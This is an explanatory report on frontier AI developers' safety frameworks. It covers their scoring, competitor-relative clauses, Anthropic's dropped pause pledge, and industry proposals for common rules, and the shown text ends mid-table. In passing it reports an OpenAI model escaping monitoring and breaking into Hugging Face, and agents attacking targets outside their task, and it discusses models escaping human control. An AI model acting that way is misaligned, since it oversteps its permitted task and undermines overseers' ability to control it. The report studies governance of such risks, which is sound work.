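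Companies may also take different precautions against the same threat, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have a capability threshold for biology. Suppose a new model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and a rival's model already offers the same help. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the new model would probably reach its High threshold. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, which should give a similar answer if the added harm is severe enough. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a literal reading, the new model would not, because the rival's model could do the same.

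Some of these differences come from beliefs about risk. Cohere's framework leaves out nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself, because the company thinks the research on these threats is too immature to show that they are likely. The framework concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; latest version 2026) measured these differences by scoring each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it never mentions the practice, 50 percent for a decent account with important gaps and 100 percent for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may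 consider".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe the practices of mature industries, which no AI company has yet matched. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best provisions |
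|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the largest gap, although companies could borrow methods from banks and airlines. The best provisions are also scattered across companies. G42 promises a yearly external audit, Nvidia holds regular safety drills, and Naver leaves final decisions to its board or a risk committee. Companies will find it harder to improve their risk analysis by copying, because nobody has good methods yet. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system are weaker still, with a median of 6 percent.

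No company publishes estimates of how likely or severe its threats are. All twelve also score below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Developers who disagree widely about the danger can therefore use the same words, promising to keep "severe" risks at an "acceptable" level.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers six areas, including companies' safety frameworks, testing, harms so far and whistleblower protection. The institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic again came first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that could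 match or exceed human abilities.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic ended its pledge in February 2026, arguing that a lone pause could leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

### How much the scores can show

Companies don't always do what their frameworks promise. xAI said it would share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Anthropic (2026) disclosed smaller lapses in a review of its framework's first year: the company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Companies can also do more than they have promised. OpenAI paused its large training run in August 2026, the month after the index criticized it for weakening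 its pause pledge.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high. Their result for Anthropic is also out of date, because they scored the version before the February 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind has changed its framework too, adding a set of "tracked" capability levels in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

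The ranking depends on what the graders count. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent in Stelling and colleagues' study. AI Lab Watch, a website that also considered research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's grades have other weaknesses. They rely mostly on what companies disclose, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the graders are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Each grader could also weight the indicators as they chose. For its grades on frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

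### Do worried leaders run stricter companies?

If beliefs about risk determine which safeguards companies adopt, those with worried leaders should have adopted frameworks earlier and written stricter ones. The table compares leaders' public positions with both sets of results. The overall score is the Future of Life Institute's average, on a scale where A is 4.0 and C is 2.0.

| Company | Leaders' public position on extreme risk | First framework | Stelling and colleagues | Institute's grade for framework | Institute's overall score |
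|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: 10–25% chance of catastrophe | September 2023 | 34% | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: a figure within roughly 10–25% | December 2023 | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis: signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk | May 2024 | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist until 2025: dismissed such fears | February 2025 | 21% | C− | 1.32 |
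| Z.ai | Defers to government guidance | None | – | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Defers to government guidance | None | – | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Elon Musk: a figure within roughly 10–25% | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Little public engagement | None | – | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Plays down the risk | None | – | F | 0.33 |

The dates fit the prediction fairly well. Amodei and Altman also signed the 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so the first three companies to publish all had leaders who had endorsed it. Mistral's leaders are the most dismissive of the risk, and the company has the lowest score.

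The scores match leaders' stated views less well. The four companies whose leaders have expressed serious concern average 1.90 overall, compared with 0.83 for Meta and Mistral, whose leaders are openly skeptical. But xAI, one of the four, scores far below the other three and only half as much as Meta. Amodei, Altman and Musk have given similar estimates of the danger, yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks score about twice as much as xAI's. With nine companies and such different kinds of statements, the averages are at best weak evidence of a link.

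xAI's framework also became weaker between the draft of February 2025 and the final version that August. The company dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. Where it had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately", it now wrote that it "may notify" them. It also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests would have exceeded them. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting its remaining thresholds to decisions about release.

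Musk may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still race to build it under weaker safety rules. The self-trust in Tan's model could explain why he would race, but not why he would accept weaker rules for his own models. He may think that xAI's approach to building AI makes stricter rules unnecessary, or that they would be too much of a burden while the company is trying to catch up, but outsiders can't tell which.

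Changes over time are also hard to explain by beliefs about risk alone. The companies that weakened their pause pledges don't seem to have become less worried. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, as long as rivals in several countries did the same. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". These leaders say the danger is serious but are less willing than before to promise to stop alone, probably because they fear losing ground to competitors rather than because they expect less harm.

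### Customers, staff, laws and money

Business customers don't seem to have led AI developers to adopt strict rules. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI to many large companies, each score 18 percent in Stelling and colleagues' study, and Cohere, which also concentrates on businesses, scores 8 percent. Customers may have more influence on which risks a company covers. Cohere, for example, emphasizes malware and illegal discrimination, harms that a corporate buyer could be sued over.

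Mistral, which releases open-weight models, told Axios that the businesses using them can build in the safety controls they need. It also sees a danger in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone. So Mistral disagrees with the graders partly about who should apply the safeguards. Leaving controls to users works for a bank that wants a reliable chatbot, but not for someone who downloads a model to misuse it and doesn't want to add controls.

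Employees may explain more of the differences between frameworks than customers do. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic largely out of concern about safety, and its framework has some of the strongest protections for employees who report violations. xAI's founder is also concerned about safety, but the company has not built a comparable safety team. This suggests that a leader's concern becomes rules only when people have the time and authority to work on safety. The evidence isn't conclusive, because strict companies also attract worried employees.

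Laws help to explain why companies have frameworks and keep updating them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union, and Anthropic had written a similar one in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Companies can comply with these laws without agreeing about the danger, as with the registries' login rules.

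Money doesn't explain how the frameworks rank. Google and Meta are far richer than Anthropic, but their frameworks score lower, with only 12 and 15 percent on governance. Money probably matters more for the safeguards themselves. A company short of computing power would find it hard to devote another 20 percent to monitoring, whatever its leaders believe about risk.

The companies also face different hazards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable models, so they have had the most reason to plan for a model crossing a threshold. A company with weaker models may reasonably do less for now. It can also promise more, because it is less likely to have to keep the promise soon. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be why 16 of their 65 top scores belong to companies outside the leading five.

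## Safeguards that depend on what rival AI developers do

A safety framework normally bases a company's safeguards on what its own models can do. Several frameworks also let the company use weaker safeguards if a rival's model is already as dangerous. This is a competitor-relative clause, a provision that makes a developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Such a clause means that a company that thinks the danger is slight can lead one that thinks it is grave to lower its safeguards, even if neither changes its view of the danger.

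### Risk compared with what?

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. Suppose the chance of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon is 1 percent a year without AI, 3 percent with the models already on the market and 3.1 percent with a new model added. The market including the new model then adds 2.1 percentage points relative to a world without AI, while the new model adds only 0.1 points relative to what rivals already offer. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to release the model will probably prefer the smaller one.

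In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because absolute risk is hard to estimate for rare catastrophes. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Developers can instead use human performance, their own previous model or the tools available in a particular year. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had a worse safety record.

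As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organizations with a safety framework referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. GovAI's count of 13 includes Shanghai AI Lab, which METR's list of twelve companies omits.

### How the clauses differ

The table compares the main provisions that came before Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026.

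| Company and date | Conduct or models of others that matter | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards |
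| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model or tool would make the same attack possible | Treat its model as below the critical threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards "accordingly" |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. To depart from the usual safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must

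- rigorously confirm that the rival has such a model without comparable safeguards
- judge that weakening its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
- stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents two companies from endlessly undercutting each other's safeguards, but it permits a large drop. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival's rate 3, OpenAI could weaken its own to just above 3. A third company with the same clause could do the same, and the rest of the industry could end up with safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

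In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed its sentence about other organizations' protocols. It kept a narrower version, which allows it to relax security for a model if public models with weaker protection have the same abilities. It also still said that some safeguards have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

Meta built a comparison with other models into its risk threshold. Williams and colleagues quote its definition, under which a model is critical only if the attack "would not occur without this particular model". If two models were equally dangerous, each could therefore fall below the threshold because the other exists, and Meta would not have to invoke an exception. Microsoft and Amazon use milder language about the help a model gives beyond existing tools, and Microsoft specifically mentions open-weight models.

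Anthropic's first two clauses differ in purpose as well as breadth. The 2023 clause was meant to let the company move faster if a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The 2024 clause, which Anthropic kept in May 2025, did not require such an emergency. It let the company lower its safeguards on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and urged the US government to act.

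OpenAI has since begun revising its rules. In May 2026 it said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about legal compliance, that it would continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework. In August it announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework, but it was still applying the framework in September, when it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers containing models during research, monitoring inside the company, protections after release and disclosing incidents.

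### What a company has to know about its rival

To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to know whether the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and whether weakening its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues argue that companies can't reliably determine any of these.

Companies have trouble judging whether even their own models are dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that the model had passed the threshold for them. To judge a rival's model, the company would have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or hard to compare. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't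 exist.

Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. A rival may keep its monitoring secret so that attackers can't evade it, or use a different technique that works equally well. People also tend to overrate their own precautions and underrate their competitors'. All of this makes it easier to conclude that the rival is less careful.

The third question depends on the kind of harm. A company might reason that its model gives no extra help to a terrorist who can already get help from a rival's. That holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think using both would probably help, because models have different strengths. A would-be attacker may also simply use the most famous chatbot.

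For accidents, the argument mostly fails because harm grows with the number of users, even when a company only copies what is already on the market. For example, a rival with 5 million users and no protection against dangerous medical advice might seriously harm one user in a million each year, or 5 people. If a company with 100 million users dropped its own protection to match and harmed users at the same rate, the yearly total would rise to 105.

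The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of systems. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent, assuming they fail independently. Several escaped models might also help one another. A competitor-relative clause therefore makes most sense when attackers already know and can easily use a freely available model, and much less sense for harms that each additional model or user can cause separately.

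Weakening a safeguard could also increase a company's legal liability. A company that once protected users against a danger can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the other mines would have made the worker ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each owner liable.

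### Four companies and a 5 percent increase

Even perfect information would not remove the problem. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which companies take small steps that each look acceptable. If the chance of a disaster starts at 1 percent a year and four companies release models in turn, each accepting a 5 percent increase over the level it finds, the chance rises to about 1.22 percent a year.

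| Company | Chance it starts from | Chance after its release | Increase it sees | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.000% | 1.050% | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 1.050% | 1.103% | 5% | 10% |
| Third | 1.103% | 1.158% | 5% | 16% |
| Fourth | 1.158% | 1.216% | 5% | 22% |

Every company has kept to the same modest limit, and the risk has risen by more than a fifth. If they continue this way, it will have more than doubled by the fifteenth release, before the end of the fourth round. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If no company could raise the risk more than 5 percent above the original 1 percent, the second company would have to offset the risk it added or hold its model back.

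Safeguards could also weaken suddenly. If one company releases a powerful model with few protections, every rival with a competitor-relative clause has a reason to weaken its own protections at the same time. The first company may sincerely think that the model is harmless or that its benefits outweigh the risk. Meta, for example, weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold. Rivals that disagree with the first company's judgment could still treat its model as their new baseline.

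This is close to the unilateralist's curse, but the other developers can still respond to the optimistic developer's decision. They could keep their safeguards, which would protect their own users from accidents.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build them in time. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, no longer includes that promise.

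Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, and repeated that statement in July.

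Anthropic gave three more specific reasons when it announced the new version. One was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. This left Anthropic with weak evidence for persuading governments and other companies to act.

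The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, and the US federal government in particular cared more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, whose highest security level for model weights is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that level "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

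Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

In Polborn's result, a careful developer that falls behind leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Anthropic makes a stronger claim, because it thinks its absence from the frontier could make the world less safe. This is closer to Tan's model, in which developers trust themselves. A rival that trusts its own methods could say the same about falling behind Anthropic. The argument therefore depends on whether Anthropic is right that it would use the lead more safely than others, which outsiders have limited means of checking.

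### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes three of the four capability thresholds in Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
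|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 safeguards at least as strong as today's | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
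| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that state-backed users, company insiders and the AI itself will not cause a catastrophe |

The fourth of RAND's five security levels is meant to protect model weights from theft by states. Anthropic used to commit to reaching this level in the future, but now only recommends it. This weakened its promises about later safeguards, though Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any already in place.

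Anthropic replaced some of what it removed with transparency. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models are worth the risks. These reports also cover some models that only its staff use.

The rules for these reports keep the old competitor-relative clause, so Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models unavoidably pose risks of their own. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on this argument, it must explain how rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also report what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,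 a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly, but nobody outside the company has to agree with it.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic lists three situations in which rivals' progress or conduct changes its own obligations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay a model? |
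|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has done so |
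| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The second and third promises strengthen safeguards because they require Anthropic to improve when its rivals do better. The first also requires caution, but it expires when a competitor catches up. Earlier clauses mainly described when a company could do less.

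In the first two rows, "highly capable" means roughly that AI can do the work of all Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research is probably doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in July that AI tools do not meet the second test if they only keep progress from slowing. The promises to delay therefore apply only to very advanced systems.

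They also leave out what may be the most likely case, a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose four companies have highly capable models, and three can make a strong argument for safety but the fourth can't. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because it requires all competitors to be safe. The third covers particular safeguards and doesn't require a delay. The appendix therefore wouldn't require Anthropic to hold back.

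Since April 2026, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause even when none of the three scenarios applies. In the July version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at the time, when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow. It now begins with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches could produce the same safeguards if every developer knew what the others were doing, but the starting point matters much more when information is poor. A company that can't tell how careful its rivals are keeps its strong safeguards under the old rule and its weaker ones under the new rule.

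### A broken promise?

Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had made it look firmer than it was, and they agree that the company failed to correct the impression. They were at first rather negative about version 3, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious, because it would have hurt the company. If the company reports that the risk is too high but carries on, the report is unlikely to attract the same attention.

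They defend the new policy by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate its contribution to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions. They prefer the third option, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

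Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on which version of its policy is considered. From October 2024, a footnote in the policy made an exception broad enough to cover much of what Anthropic now fears. The case that it did break its word is stronger under the 2023 version, whose only exception of this kind was for an extreme emergency. Companies that copied Anthropic's framework, and employees or customers who trusted it, may have relied on the 2023 promise.

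It is better for a company to admit that it expects to break a promise than to pretend otherwise, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to a minimum level of safety staffing or spending, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. These commitments wouldn't depend on what rivals do and would demand fairly little of the company. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

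### Have companies used these clauses?

There is little sign that any company has formally invoked such an exception. Williams and colleagues give no example in their October 2025 review. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its exception, and Anthropic said in July 2026 that the feared situation "has not yet arisen", which suggests that it had not needed its own exception either.

But rivals' conduct can influence a company without a formal announcement. A company with a threshold like Meta's can conclude that its model isn't uniquely dangerous. Anthropic also rewrote its whole policy because of what it expected rivals to do. So far, fear of a careless competitor has visibly changed written commitments more than any competitor's actual safeguards have through these clauses.

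### What restraint cost in 2026

In August 2026, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI added expensive safeguards while its rivals carried on. Companies would not do this if the least careful developer really set the level of safety for everyone. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and, as it later reported, restarted it on August 28. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

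OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. On August 18, many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. If the number of chips is fixed, the extra 20 percent of computing for monitoring reduces the other work they can do from 120 units to 100, or by 17 percent. Unlike the pause, this loss continues. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

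OpenAI acted because it had learned that its estimate of the danger was wrong, not because it had stopped caring about its competitors. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the escaped model because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, since another break-in could damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Those reasons hold whatever other developers do, so the case is weaker evidence about harms that fall mainly on people outside the company.

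Not all of OpenAI's rivals followed. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The guardrails may have done so, but a company that considers a rival's precaution unnecessary will also see no need to match it under a clause like Anthropic's third scenario.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had again held back a model, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, after internal safety tests. The company gave up whatever revenue that release would have earned, but it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay lasted only weeks and OpenAI remained among the leading developers.

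Anthropic accepted a training delay of its own in November 2026, along with a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve its successors. The more useful the model is, the more research is lost by waiting. The 14 days lose a little under three days' worth of work at the old pace if the model speeds up research by 20 percent, and 14 days' worth if it doubles the speed.

Companies can evidently tolerate delays of this length without any promise from their rivals. The pledge Anthropic dropped could have required a much longer delay. If a model had needed protection against the most capable state hackers, Anthropic would have had to wait for security that RAND thinks no company can yet achieve.

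## Attempts to bind every frontier AI developer to the same minimum

OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work by days or weeks in 2026 without any promise from their rivals. Leaders of both companies want rules for the whole industry before they delay work much further. In the second half of the year, the heads of the leading AI companies put forward competing plans, and six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. Europe and some American states also have binding laws, and members of Congress have proposed more.

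### What the companies proposed

The most detailed plan comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task in the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

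The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but spend more time making them safe, and Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

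In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to a Chinese report, InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), the legislation would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors; Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day version. It would also let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

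Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers work. He wants a law because a single careless company could endanger the public even if the others were careful. He also believes competition can raise standards. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for caution to spread, but he offers only his own experience as evidence.

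Hours after the second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise as safety research advances, and developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each threshold. According to InfoQ, they argue that people might lose control of a system far beyond their understanding even if its goals perfectly matched human goals. Amodei's last principle also ties progress to safeguards. The two companies differ more over enforcement, since Anthropic wants legislation and OpenAI wants the industry to agree on a standard first.

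Companies can't keep to a common limit unless they measure capability in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. InfoQ reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that helped solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37 percent, and the newest model gave it 47 percent. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Basing the limit on it would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

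In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led AI standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). FINRA is a private organization that oversees the American brokerage industry, which funds it. It writes rules and can fine or expel members, under the supervision of a federal agency. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong, so FINRA controls access to the market. An AI standards body would need similar power over a developer that considered its tests pointless. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

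### The companies that disagreed

Other companies were less enthusiastic about common rules. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) describes their views in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, drawing partly on the *Financial Times*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to build safe AI. He rejects a common pace and common rules for the whole industry, though he does not oppose independent evaluation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia is wary of a general slowdown.

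Liability can deter harm that a court can trace to a company and that the company can pay for. OpenAI, for example, faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic has warned investors that it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026). A company also can't pay more than it is worth, so one worth $500 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage could cover a quarter of it at most. Relying on liability therefore makes more sense for someone who expects manageable accidents than for someone who fears a catastrophe.

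Elon Musk of xAI agrees with Amodei that AI development should slow down but distrusts a supervisory body led by the large AI companies. He suggested instead that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" let rivals test their models before release. No single company would control the process, but a company could exaggerate problems with a rival's model to delay its release, and the testers would learn a lot about one another's technology.

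### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics see some of these plans as attempts at regulatory capture, in which an industry turns rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage. 정 reports that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying about doubled from a year earlier to $2.22 million, while Anthropic's about tripled to $3.53 million.

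David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a more specific accusation about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 computing operations. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, and Sacks put today's frontier at about 10^27, a hundred times Anthropic's figure. The draft also counted any computing used to modify a model after training, so Sacks argued that a startup that adapted a downloaded model could have to pay for audits, embedded evaluators and incident reports. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 40 percent for one with $50 million.

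Amodei answers this kind of criticism by saying that the rules he supports fall only or disproportionately on frontier companies. Sacks quoted that statement and said the draft contradicted it. The low threshold supports Sacks's objection, but lawmakers could protect startups without giving up the rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. California also counts computing used for later modifications, but it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

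A high threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10^27 operations would miss a model below that limit that could help an attacker as much as last year's best one.

The companies that oppose common rules have commercial interests too.

| Company | Position in 2026 | How it could help the company |
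|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Legal limits on pace, with audits and embedded evaluators | Makes it harder for challengers to catch up |
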